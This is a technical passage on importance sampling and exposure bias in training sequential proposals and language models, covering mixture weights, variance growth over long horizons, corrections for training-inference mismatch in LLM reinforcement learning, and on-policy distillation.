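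The weight of a rollout should not depend on which source produced it. If the program calculated each weight by dividing by the density of the rollout's own source, a B from the proposal would weigh 9 and a B from the prior would weigh 0.9. The averages would still be correct in the long run, but the occasional weight of 9 would make them erratic. Dividing by the mixture density gives every B the same weight, 3.2.

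Researchers in computer graphics reached the same rule in the same year. *Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering* (Veach and Guibas, 1995) combined samples from several distributions, each suited to a different difficulty in rendering an image. Hanrahan's lecture slides *Multiple Importance Sampling* (2002) illustrate this with the reflection of a round lamp in a rough surface. The program can send light rays towards the lamp or in the directions the surface tends to reflect light, and the better choice depends on the lamp's size and the surface's roughness.

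Suppose the program draws equally many samples from densities $p_1$ and $p_2$ to estimate the integral of $f$. A sample from $p_1$ would normally contribute $f/p_1$. Veach and Guibas's "balance heuristic" multiplies this by $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$, which leaves

$$\frac{f(x)}{p_1(x)}\cdot\frac{p_1(x)}{p_1(x)+p_2(x)}=\frac{f(x)}{p_1(x)+p_2(x)}.$$

The source cancels out, and the denominator is twice the density of an equal mixture. *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling* (Owen and Zhou, 2000) reduced the error further by using the fact that every density in the mixture integrates to 1.

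*Optimal multiple importance sampling* (2019) derives weights that can beat the balance heuristic by more than Veach and Guibas's bounds suggested. These weights can be negative, which is harmless when estimating a pixel's brightness. But training a proposal minimises a weighted sum of $-\log q$, so the network could lower its loss without limit by making a path with a negative weight less and less probable.

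Using the single density also requires the program to calculate both $p(x)$ and $q(x\mid y)$ for every rollout, including the proposal's density for paths that came from the prior. Many simulators can produce a path but cannot calculate its probability, so the method needs an approximation to work with them.

### Choosing the source once or at every step

The program could also choose between the prior and the proposal at every step, as DAgger does with the expert and the learner. The density of a rollout is then a product:

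$$m_{\text{step}}(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\Big[a\,p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})+(1-a)\,q(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},y)\Big].$$

This looks like a small change, but it removes most of the protection. When the program chooses once per rollout, $p(x)/m(x)$ is at most $1/a$ for a path of any length. When it chooses at every step, each step can contribute a factor of up to $1/a$, so the limit is $(1/a)^T$. For $a=0.2$ and ten steps:

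| | Once per rollout | At every step |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible $p(x)/m(x)$ | 5 | about 9.8 million |
| Chance that a rollout comes entirely from the prior | 20% | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that a rollout comes entirely from the proposal | 80% | 11% |
| Guaranteed share of the proposal's effective sample size | 80% | 11% |

The ratio approaches its limit of 9.8 million only when the proposal gives almost no probability to each step of the path. Steps where the prior and the proposal agree multiply the ratio by 1, so a path on which they disagree at only two steps has a ratio of at most 25. But moderate disagreement at every step still produces a large ratio. If the prior gives B a probability of 0.1 at each step and the proposal gives it 0.01, the path that takes B ten times has a ratio of about 340,000. Choosing the source once per rollout gives the same path a ratio of 5.

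Choosing between the prior and the proposal at every step has the advantage of producing paths that neither would be likely to produce alone, such as a proposal's mistake followed by a step from the prior. But it also interrupts drift, as the expert's steps do in DAgger, so the training data contain few long drifts. Choosing once per rollout is better if the aim is to cover the posterior with reliable weights.

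### Whole-rollout weights remove the drifted states

A proposal needs training on the states that its own errors lead to, and the mixture produces plenty of those, since most of its rollouts come from the proposal. The importance weights then largely cancel them. Suppose the program multiplies the training loss for a whole rollout by $w(x)$. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim m}\Big[w(x)\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log q_\phi(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},y)\Big]
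= p(y)\;\mathbb E_{x\sim p(x\mid y)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log q_\phi(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},y)\Big].$$

The mixture density cancels, so the right-hand side is an average over paths from the posterior. Each state gets the emphasis it would have if the posterior had produced the rollouts, so this is teacher forcing with the posterior as the expert.

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 mixed rollouts pass through a certain drifted state, but only 1% of posterior paths do. After weighting, those 200 rollouts count as much as 10 unweighted ones. If no posterior path passes through the state, their weight is zero. Weighting therefore removes nearly all the training data from the states where the proposal most needs it.

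As intended, the weights correct for outcomes such as B that the posterior contains but the proposal lacks. Drift is the opposite problem, because it takes the proposal to states that the posterior rarely reaches.

### Weighting only what comes after a state

To keep a drifted state in the training data, the program can accept the state as it is and weight only the steps that follow it. The question is then what the right next position would be, given that the path has already reached this point. For a state at step $t$:

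1. Run a rollout from either source up to step $t$, and keep the positions $x_{1:t-1}$ without any weight.
2. From there, draw $K$ continuations to the end of the path, a share $a$ from the prior and the rest from the proposal.
3. Give each continuation the weight below, then rescale the $K$ weights to sum to one.
4. Train the network to predict the first position of each continuation, in proportion to its weight.

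$$v_t=\frac{p(x_{t:T}\mid x_{1:t-1})\;p(y_{t:T}\mid x_{1:T})}{a\,p(x_{t:T}\mid x_{1:t-1})+(1-a)\,q(x_{t:T}\mid x_{1:t-1},y)}$$

The formula assumes that each reading depends only on the positions up to that time. The likelihood of the earlier readings is then the same for all $K$ continuations, so it cancels in the rescaling. As $K$ grows, the weighted distribution of first positions approaches $p(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1},y)$, the exact distribution that the proposal should have in that state, which accounts for later readings. In effect, this is DAgger with labels from sampling instead of from an expert.

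In the tracking example, if a path has drifted to 6 and the final reading is 3, the path's next position should be near 4.2. Whole-rollout weights would give this path almost no weight, because a path through 6 fits the readings badly. With future-only weights, the network trains on this state as often as the rollouts reach it, and the target is still centred on 4.2.

The program has to choose between the prior and the proposal again in step 2. If it let the original rollout continue, a path that the prior would hardly ever produce would almost certainly have come from the proposal, which would keep extending it. The prior would then give no protection in the states where the proposal is least reliable. If the program chooses again, the weights are again at most the largest remaining likelihood divided by $a$.

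Computing the labels takes a lot of simulation. With $T=10$ and $K=20$, labelling every state of one rollout takes 1,100 simulated steps, while labelling one randomly chosen state per rollout takes 110 on average. Using a single continuation per state would take far fewer steps, but its rescaled weight is always 1, so the network would learn to copy whatever the mixture did.

Skipping the rescaling avoids that problem and still gives the right target in each state, but drifted states again lose some emphasis. The average weight in a state is the probability of the remaining readings given that state, which is lower when the state has drifted. For the reading of 3, this probability is about a third as large from position 6 as from position 2, and several readings can reduce it much further.

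### When the choice of weights matters

With unlimited data and a network that can represent the right distribution in every state, both methods lead to the same proposal in every state to which they both give nonzero weight. Emphasis then affects only how fast the network learns. Real networks have limited capacity and learn from limited data, so more emphasis on one state can increase errors in another.

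As an extreme case, suppose a network can learn only one probability of B and must use it everywhere. The correct value is 50% in familiar states and 90% in drifted ones, and the proposal spends 20% of its time in drifted states. Whole-rollout weights put 1% of the emphasis there and teach the network a value of 50.4%. Future-only weights put 20% there and teach it 58%. These are the forward KL divergences from the correct distribution:

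| Weights | Familiar states | Drifted states | Average with 20% drifted | Average with 1% drifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rollout | 0.000 | 0.362 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| Future only | 0.013 | 0.252 | 0.061 | 0.015 |

When the proposal runs freely, future-only weights reduce the average error by about 16%. The last column applies to a program that resamples often, which removes most drifted particles before they go any further. In that case, whole-rollout weights give about a quarter of the error that future-only weights do. The better choice therefore depends on how the engineer will run the proposal, because training on drifted states helps a sampler without resampling more than it helps a particle filter.

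Both methods avoid the flaw of scheduled sampling, which pairs the model's own prefix with the next word of an unrelated reference. In the language whose only sentences are AA and BB, a program using future-only weights would start from the model's first word, say A, and draw the second word from the prior or the proposal. The prior always continues with A. If the proposal continues with B, the weight is zero because AB has zero probability under the model of the language, so all the training weight correctly falls on A. Whole-rollout weights are also zero for AB, for the same reason.

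The targets are correct because the program can calculate the probability of any continuation from any prefix. This is impossible with only a collection of captions, so the solution is available for inference with a known model but not for ordinary language modelling.

### Lost clusters and rare failures

The broad part of the mixture can be a distribution other than the prior. In the wake update that kept all 20 clusters, Le, Kosiorek and colleagues took 20% of their draws from a uniform distribution and divided by the mixture's density when computing the importance weights. Each cluster therefore had at least a 1% chance per draw. A batch had 100 data points with two draws each, so a cluster that the network had stopped proposing still had an 87% chance of appearing at least once per update. The researchers report that the method worked for a range of uniform shares and did about as well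 as the ordinary wake update when there were many draws.

Draws from the prior would have helped less in that experiment, because the model was still learning and at first gave the later clusters almost no probability. A uniform distribution is practical for 20 clusters but not for long paths, since 20 options at each of ten steps give about 10 trillion paths, nearly all of them implausible. When a sequence model is trustworthy, its prior is usually the more useful broad distribution.

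Ordinary draws are also a poor way to estimate the chance of a rare failure, because few or none of them will include one. Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, train a sampler to find failures whose probability ranges from about 3 in 100 to about 1 in 4 million across their tests. Their method, FAMIS, trains for 700 rounds, often with 100 samples in each. At a failure rate of one in a million, 70,000 ordinary draws would have only a 7% chance of including a failure. The broad part of their mixture is therefore a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often.

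The rest of the mixture consists of bell curves passed through a shared normalizing flow, an invertible network that can calculate the density of its own samples. Helal and Elvira recommend starting with 30–50% of samples from the Cauchy distribution and reducing that share to 5–15%. If the share is too small, sampling can miss failure regions, while a share near 50% makes training noisier and slower.

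On a test with 51 variables and a true failure probability of 13.7 in a million, FAMIS gave an average estimate of 13.6. REIN, an earlier method that also uses flows, gave 3.0. REIN's estimates varied by only about 3% between runs, so agreement between runs didn't show that they were accurate. The two methods differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Cauchy share.

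FAMIS uses the Cauchy distribution only during training. The final estimate comes from the learned mixture alone, so the limit on the weights no longer applies. In one of Helal and Elvira's tests, the failures lie in four separate, equally likely regions. With two learned components, the relative error was 49% with 100 samples per round and 38% with 1,000. With four components, it was 2% and 1%, respectively. One would expect an error near 50% if the sampler usually found only two of the four regions. Drawing a small share of the final sample from the Cauchy distribution would be an easy precaution, though those draws alone might be too scattered to estimate the missing regions well.

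### A teacher in place of the prior

In robotics, the other source of rollouts has often been better than the learner rather than broader. Guided policy search, which Levine and Koltun introduced in 2013, adds rollouts from a trajectory optimiser to the policy's own and combines them using importance weights. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, infers what a demonstrator is trying to achieve and applies importance weights to a mixture of demonstrations and the learner's rollouts. In both methods, the added rollouts lead the learner to good behaviour that it would be unlikely to find alone.

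Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, did something similar with language models. They trained a small student on text it had written itself, with a larger teacher model scoring that text. The loss was the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is now the student and $p$ the teacher. Small students sometimes found degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher considered highly probable. To steer them away from it, the researchers drew each token from a mixture with a 20% share for the teacher:

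$$\tilde p(y_t\mid y_{<t})=0.2\,p(y_t\mid y_{<t})+0.8\,q(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prompt and the tokens before token $t$. The loss is an average over the student's own text, so the correct weight for token $t$ is the product of $q/\tilde p$ over all tokens through $t$. Each factor is at most 1.25, but over 100 tokens the product could in principle reach almost 5 billion. Gu, Dong and colleagues found that the product made training too noisy, so they kept only the factor for the current token.

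That shortcut of using only the current factor also leaves prefixes at their frequencies in the mixture, whereas the full product would reweight them to match the student's own text. The student therefore trains mostly on its own tokens, with the teacher regularly supplying some, much as in DAgger when the expert still takes some of the steps. The gradient no longer exactly matches that of the original loss, and the student gets less practice with long stretches of its own text.

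They tested the teacher's share by distilling a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters into one with 125 million. The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer:

| Training method | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.4 | 24.6 |
| Without the teacher's share | 22.3 | 20.4 |

When the student was trained without the teacher's tokens, the training loss still fell, but the student learned to write short, repetitive or meaningless text to which the teacher assigned high probability. In one example, the user asked for words that could replace the asterisk in "we * to know". This student answered "We to know", while a student trained with the full method gave a list that included "want", "need" and "ought".

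A 20% share worked well for most model sizes, and larger students were less sensitive to the share used. Since the comparison in the table used the smallest student, larger ones may gain less. The full method also reduced exposure bias. Its student's excess accumulated error stopped growing after about 150 tokens, while that of students trained with standard distillation kept rising. This is probably mostly because the method trains on the student's own text, whereas standard distillation uses correct prefixes or text from the teacher.

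*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, which mixes whole solutions instead of single tokens. LUFFY builds on a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem and learns to make the better ones more likely. If every solution is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. LUFFY adds solutions from a stronger model to the group, so the learner has a successful example even when all its own attempts fail.

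An exact importance weight divides the learner's probability for each token by the stronger model's. LUFFY replaces that denominator with 1 and passes the learner's probability, $\pi$, through the function $\pi/(\pi+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a small constant. With $\gamma=0.1$, a token with a learner probability of 0.01 has about eight times the effect on training that it would have if the training signal were proportional to $\pi$. The learner can therefore learn steps it would almost never try, but the result is no longer an unbiased estimate of the original objective.

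The stronger model's solutions show the learner new approaches, but the learner still needs its own rollouts to practice recovering from its mistakes.

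## Why importance weights fail on long sequences

The exact importance weight for a rollout is a product with one factor per step, so small mismatches between the proposal and the target multiply. When rollouts are long, a few of them can end up with nearly all the weight, even if the proposal is close to the target at every step. For this reason, MiniLLM and LUFFY both replaced the exact weight with a rougher one.

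### How quickly the weights spread

Let $w_t$ be the weight factor at step $t$, scaled so that it averages 1 over the proposal's choices, and let $W=\prod_t w_t$. The product also averages 1, but its square does not. If the squared factor has the same average at every step, whatever came before, then

$$\mathbb E_q[W^2]=\big(\mathbb E_q[w_t^2]\big)^T .$$

With many draws, the effective sample size per draw is $1/\mathbb E_q[W^2]$. A mean squared weight of 1.1 at one step reduces the effective sample size by only 9%. Over 100 such steps, however, the mean squared weight grows to $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, so 13,800 draws have an effective sample size of about one.

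A small mismatch at each step is enough to produce that figure. If each step is a coin flip, for example, the proposal could give heads 50% of the time and the target about 66%.

The average squared weight can exaggerate the problem, because a few enormous and extremely rare weights dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found a better guide. Let $L=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ be the forward KL divergence, which is the average of $\log W$ over samples from the target. They proved that about $e^L$ samples are both necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. With $n=e^{L+t}$ samples, the average error in estimating the mean of a quantity $f$ is at most

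$$\lVert f\rVert\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr\nolimits_p\big(\log W>L+t/2\big)}\right),$$

where $\lVert f\rVert$ is the root mean square of $f$ under the target. With $e^{L-t}$ samples, the average weight, which should be 1, is likely to be far too small. A similar result holds for rescaled weights.

The KL divergence of a path is the sum of the average divergences at each step. If every step adds a similar amount, the number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the horizon. For the coin flips:

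| Steps | Average squared weight | $e^L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 160 |
| 1,000 | $2.5\times10^{41}$ | $1.2\times10^{22}$ |

*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $e^L$ never exceeds the average squared weight, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. The variance can even be infinite when $L$ is finite.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the threshold $e^L$ is shorthand for a more precise theorem. The threshold is sharp only if $\log W$ stays close to its average. In the 100-step example, the standard deviation of $\log W$ under the target is about 3.1, or a factor of 22 in $W$ in either direction. The figure of 160 samples is therefore rough, but at 1,000 steps no realistic number of samples is enough.

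### Loops can make the variance infinite

Some simulators have no fixed number of steps because they redraw a random value until it meets a condition. For example, a program can pick a point inside a circle by drawing points from the surrounding square until one lands in the circle. *Amortized Rejection Sampling in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Naderiparizi, Ścibior and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where inference compilation learns a proposal for the draws in such a loop. The usual importance weight includes a factor for every rejected draw, and the number of rejected draws has no limit.

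Suppose draws from the prior pass the check 20% of the time, draws from the proposal pass 50% of the time, and the two distributions otherwise agree. A rejected draw then has a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and an accepted draw has a factor of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Each extra rejection halves the probability of the path but multiplies its squared weight by 2.56. Paths with one more rejection therefore add 1.28 times as much to the average squared weight, and the sum is infinite. In general, the variance is infinite if

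$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\right)^2\mathbf 1\{z\text{ is rejected}\}\right]\ge 1 .$$

In this example, any proposal that passes the check at least 36% of the time meets the condition. So a proposal can waste fewer draws than the prior and still give much worse estimates.

Naderiparizi and colleagues leave the rejected draws out of the weight and instead multiply the accepted draw's factor by the ratio of the proposal's acceptance rate to the prior's. In the example, this gives $0.4\times0.5/0.2=1$ for every path, however many draws it took. The acceptance rates are seldom known, so the method estimates them with extra draws. The weights remain correct on average, and their variance is finite whenever it would be finite with the exact rates.

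Naderiparizi and colleagues compared the usual weights with the new ones on a program that generates normally distributed numbers by drawing points in a circle. For one set of readings, the usual weights had not converged after 100,000 draws, while the new ones had. The usual weights worked for some other readings, but they say there is no way in practice to identify the cases where the usual weights fail.

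### When no sample reaches the answer

Mixing in prior rollouts also keeps the variance finite when the likelihood is bounded, because it limits every weight. But it can't help if the prior's rollouts never fit the data.

Suppose a path must match 20 readings exactly, and a prior rollout has a 50% chance of matching each one. It matches all 20 about once in a million attempts. If a program runs 1,000 rollouts and takes 20% of them from the prior, the chance that any of those 200 matches is about 1 in 5,000, so a fifth of the rollouts are almost always wasted. The limit on the weights still holds, but it is about 5 million times the average weight.

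The effective sample size does not reveal this kind of failure if the samples also miss part of the target. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an extreme example, shown here with a million points. The proposal picks each point with equal probability. The target gives half of its probability to the last point and divides the rest equally among the others. In 1,000 draws, there is a 99.9% chance that the last point never appears. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is exactly 1,000, although the samples miss half of the target's probability.

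In that example every weight is 0.5 before rescaling, although the average should be 1. Someone who knew the posterior's denominator could spot the problem, but in most inference problems the denominator is unknown, and rescaling removes the evidence. The rule based on KL divergence also underestimates the number of draws needed, because the log weight under the target has two very different values and isn't close to its average. $e^L$ is only 500, but a reliable answer takes more than a million draws.

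Another common check is to estimate the variance from the samples and stop sampling when the estimate is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for any tolerance, this test will probably pass by some fixed sample size, regardless of how hard the problem is. That size can be astronomically large, so the theorem is mainly an objection in principle. But they also show a practical failure with 100 coin flips, where the proposal gives heads 50% of the time and the target 70%. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large.

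They suggest repeating the sampling several times and averaging the largest weight's share of the total. If that average is below about 1%, the sample is probably large enough. This test worked much better on the coin flips, but it also fails on the million points, because equal weights don't show that one is missing. Running the sampler on simulated data with a known hidden path can reveal a missed mode if the simulator produces that mode often enough.

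### What the usual remedies give up

Rescaling the weights to sum to one prevents any single sample from making an estimate enormous. It introduces some bias, and the number of samples needed still grows exponentially. With too few samples, one of them may get nearly all of the weight.

Truncation replaces each weight $w$ with $\min(w,C)$, which limits the variance. But the largest weights often belong to the outcomes that the proposal undersamples. In the earlier example, the posterior gives A and B equal probability, while the proposal returns B only 1% of the time. With weights scaled to average 1, B has a weight of 50. Capping it at 10 raises the effective sample size per draw from 0.04 to 0.29 but reduces B's share of the total weight from 50% to 17%, so a proposal trained on these samples would still undersample B.

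One-step weights, like the ones in MiniLLM, avoid the exponential growth, but they don't correct the state distribution.

Resampling keeps the weights from building up. In the example with 20 exact matches, about half of the particles survive each reading, and copies of the survivors replace the rest. A filter with 100 particles would almost certainly get through all 20 steps, while sampling complete rollouts from the prior would take about a million attempts. But resampling also makes the paths less varied, and it can't remove a path until its mistake shows up in a reading.

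Tempering raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the 100-step coin example, taking the square root of every weight increases the effective sample size from 0.007% of the draws to about 7%. But the weighted samples now represent a coin that gives heads 58% of the time instead of 66%. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes tempering as an alternative to drawing more samples, since it reduces the divergence between target and proposal. A sampler can avoid this bias by moving through a series of intermediate targets, each close to the one before, until it reaches the full posterior. This takes more computation, and the sampler may not recover a mode it loses early.

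### Training losses without importance weights

The weights are there to correct an average over the wrong samples. A different kind of loss avoids them by using a condition that must hold on every path. For a correct proposal, $q(x\mid y)$ equals $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, so training can penalise any violation of that equation:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TB}}(x)=\big(\log Z+\log q(x\mid y)-\log p(x)-\log p(y\mid x)\big)^2 .$$

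Here $x$ is the whole path and $Z$ is a number that the program learns along with the proposal. This is the trajectory balance loss for a path built in one fixed order. If the loss is zero on every path, the proposal equals the posterior and $Z$ equals $p(y)$. The log-variance loss removes $Z$ by minimising the variance of $\log[p(x)\,p(y\mid x)/q(x\mid y)]$ over a batch of paths. The perfect solution is the same whether the paths come from the prior, the proposal, or any other source that could produce every possible path.

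The logarithm makes these losses much less sensitive to extreme paths. In the A/B example, B's weight is 99 times A's, but its log weight is only 4.6 higher. In the coin example, the standard deviation of the log weight under the proposal grows from about 3.3 after 100 steps to about 10 after 1,000, when the average squared weight exceeds $10^{41}$.

These losses train on each path as often as the source produces it, so unlike whole-rollout importance weights, they keep drifted states in the training data. The choice of source therefore determines which errors a network reduces most when it is too small to match the posterior everywhere.

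The losses still need samples that reach every mode, and they require exact probabilities for $p$ and $q$. A path that is impossible under the model also causes problems, because its log probability is minus infinity. One number for a whole path also gives little information about which step was wrong. Subtrajectory balance applies a similar condition to parts of a path, using a second learned function to estimate the total probability still available from each intermediate state.

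*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) combines these losses with sequential Monte Carlo, a particle method. The learned sampler provides the proposals, and the second function provides the intermediate targets. The resulting particles become training paths for the sampler. Importance weights still help select those paths, but errors in the weights don't change which solution minimises the loss. Tempering the weights when they become too uneven therefore carries less risk of permanent bias.

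Choi and colleagues train the proposal only with trajectory balance and the second function only with subtrajectory balance, because other combinations worked less well or were unstable. They also reuse earlier samples from a buffer. They tested the method on continuous and discrete artificial distributions with several modes, and on the shapes of a small molecule, alanine dipeptide. They report better coverage of the modes and more stable training than with earlier methods. Their discrete sampler can build a sequence by adding symbols at either end, so several paths can lead to the same sequence. The loss then needs an extra term for the probability of each path given the finished sequence.

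### When two programs run the same language model

Importance weights have become a practical problem in reinforcement learning for language models, the kind of training that LUFFY builds on. For speed, engineers use one program to generate the model's answers and another to calculate the updates. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers and order operations differently. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that one program gave some tokens a probability of 1 while the other gave them a probability of 0.

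Such large disagreements are rare, but they can ruin a training run. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared two training runs that differed only in their generation software. Both used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. With ordinary software, the model's score on competition mathematics fell from 0.29 to 0.07 after step 280. With software that exactly matched the training program, the score kept improving and reached 0.53.

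The token-level correction multiplies each token's update by

$$k_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The sequence-level correction multiplies these ratios over the whole answer. Li and Liu (2025) describe the trade-off between token-level and sequence-level weights. Token-level weights leave a bias that can grow with $T^2$, because they do not correct the prefixes. Exact sequence-level weights have no bias, but their variance can grow like $(1+c)^T$, where $1+c$ is the largest average squared weight at any step. For an answer of 4,096 tokens, $(1+c)^T$ is about 60 when $c=0.001$ and about $5\times10^{17}$ when $c=0.01$.

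Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* why token-level weights can work anyway. If every ratio is close to 1, the product is approximately 1 plus the sum of the small deviations, and the token-level objective is a good first approximation. This holds only if the generation and training programs compute nearly the same probabilities and the model that wrote the answers is not much older than the one being trained.

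The theoretical guarantees are weak at these lengths. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far the token-level objective can be from the true change in reward. For 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's new bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with more detailed measurements, but both are still too loose to guarantee an improvement. The paper proposes dropping an entire answer if the two distributions differ too much at any token.

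Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the main corrections on three mixture-of-experts models. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks over three training runs:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
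| Token ratio, capped | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Tokens with extreme ratios dropped | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Sequence ratio, capped | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Sequences with extreme ratios dropped | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| More precise number format (FP16) | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Cap adjusted to the token's probability | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The last row shows Yu and colleagues' proposed method. It caps the ratio at $1+2.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the training program's probability for the token, with a small minimum allowance for rounding. The cap is about 3.1 for a token with a probability of 10% and 1.02 for one at 99%. A fixed cap mostly affects low-probability tokens, because the same numerical error changes their ratios much more.

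The new cap had the best average on all three models, but its lead over dropping extreme tokens was less than a point, and the standard deviation between training runs of a single method was as high as 2.5 points. The models trained on short school mathematics problems, so the comparison gives little information about answers of many thousands of tokens, where the bias of token-level weights should be worst.

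A badly chosen cap did far more harm than no correction. When Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap to 1.13, the cap affected about as many tokens as their method did (4.3% against 3.8%), but average accuracy on the first model fell to 8.9%. They also found that ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance, so there is little reason to raise the small ones. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), the guide to this feature in the training library verl, gives typical caps of 1.5 to 5 for token ratios and 2 to 10 for sequence ratios.

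Other engineers combine the two levels. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, capping token ratios and also rejecting whole answers with a large total mismatch came closest to the run with matching software. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes rejecting answers by the geometric mean of their token ratios, and reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 adopted this rule. The geometric mean keeps long answers from failing the test just because they are long. If every ratio is 0.999, the product over 4,000 tokens is about 0.018, but the geometric mean is still 0.999.

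*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that these corrections sometimes only delay a collapse, and proposes adjusting the learning rate during training instead. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) avoids importance ratios. When the two programs agree, the gradients of the log probabilities average to zero over the possible next tokens, so only differences in reward change the model. A mismatch adds a constant push unrelated to reward, which the method calculates at every prefix and subtracts. The remaining update still measures the effect of reward under the sampling program's distribution, so this correction is not exact either.

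The alternative is to reduce the mismatch. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute it to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, which is less precise than FP16. The next value after 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and about 1.001 in FP16. They report that switching to FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch and improves training across many models and algorithms. Switching also avoids the need to calculate correction ratios, which they estimate adds roughly 25% to training compute.

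Yu and colleagues found much smaller gains from FP16, probably because mixture-of-experts models have another problem besides rounding. A tiny numerical difference can send a token through a different sub-network, which changes the token's probability much more than rounding alone would. Qi and colleagues point out that even when importance weights fully correct the updates, those updates optimise the model as the training program runs it, while users get answers from the generation program.

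## When the teacher is also in unfamiliar states

DAgger and related methods assume that the expert can give the right next step in any state the learner reaches. For language models, the expert is usually a stronger model, called the teacher. But the teacher is also a sequential predictor trained on its own data, so a partial solution with a mistake in the third line can be as unfamiliar to it as to the student.

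### On-policy distillation

Standard distillation is teacher forcing with the teacher's next-token probabilities as targets. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes its own probability for each token of that answer, given the student's tokens before it.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

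With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, the training signal for token $t$ is

$$A_t=\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log q(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal $A_t$ is $\log 0.2$, or about −1.6. Averaged over tokens sampled from the student, $-A_t$ is the reverse KL divergence, which MiniLLM also minimises.

The teacher only has to score the text, which takes much less time than writing it, and every token gets its own signal. But as Zhang (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, a negative signal doesn't show which token would have been better. Some systems therefore compare the two models' probabilities for many or all possible next tokens. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* that the exact gradient for a whole answer would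 add the signals of all later tokens to that of the current one. Standard programs use only the current token's signal, so they don't account for the later errors a token causes.

Zhang traces the method to generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues published in 2023. A setting in GKD controls how much of the training text the student writes, and the rest comes from a fixed data set. A 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab popularised the version with one signal per token. Technical reports on Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 describe some form of on-policy distillation. The models' developers use it to pass skills from large models to small ones, combine several specialised teachers, and keep later training from undoing earlier gains.

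In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-8B to teach a model with 4 billion parameters. On the 2024 AIME, the student scored 57.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.4% with on-policy distillation. Typical versions of the method took 36 to 48 GPU hours. An offline version, which collects the student's answers and the teacher's scores once and reuses them, scored 66.4%.

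### Prefix failure

Jiang and colleagues use the term prefix failure for a text that contains an error and cannot reach the right answer unless later text corrects it. Suppose a student solving an equation writes $x=7$ when the answer is 5. A plausible next token could either continue the calculation with 7 or begin a correction, as "Wait" does. The teacher gives both kinds of token some probability, because a model of text has to allow for writers who don't notice their mistakes.

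Neither reverse nor forward KL makes good use of this split. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, so if the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1%, the teacher's higher probability for it has little effect. Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probability, so it pushes the student hard towards a token it almost never uses, which can make training unstable.

The teacher also scores the student's text only after it is finished. At the next position, the calculation has already continued with 7, and the teacher may favor "Wait" again. The student therefore learns the first word of a correction in many places but never the rest of the correction. Jiang and colleagues accept that this still has some value, because a student that writes "Wait" more often may then correct itself.

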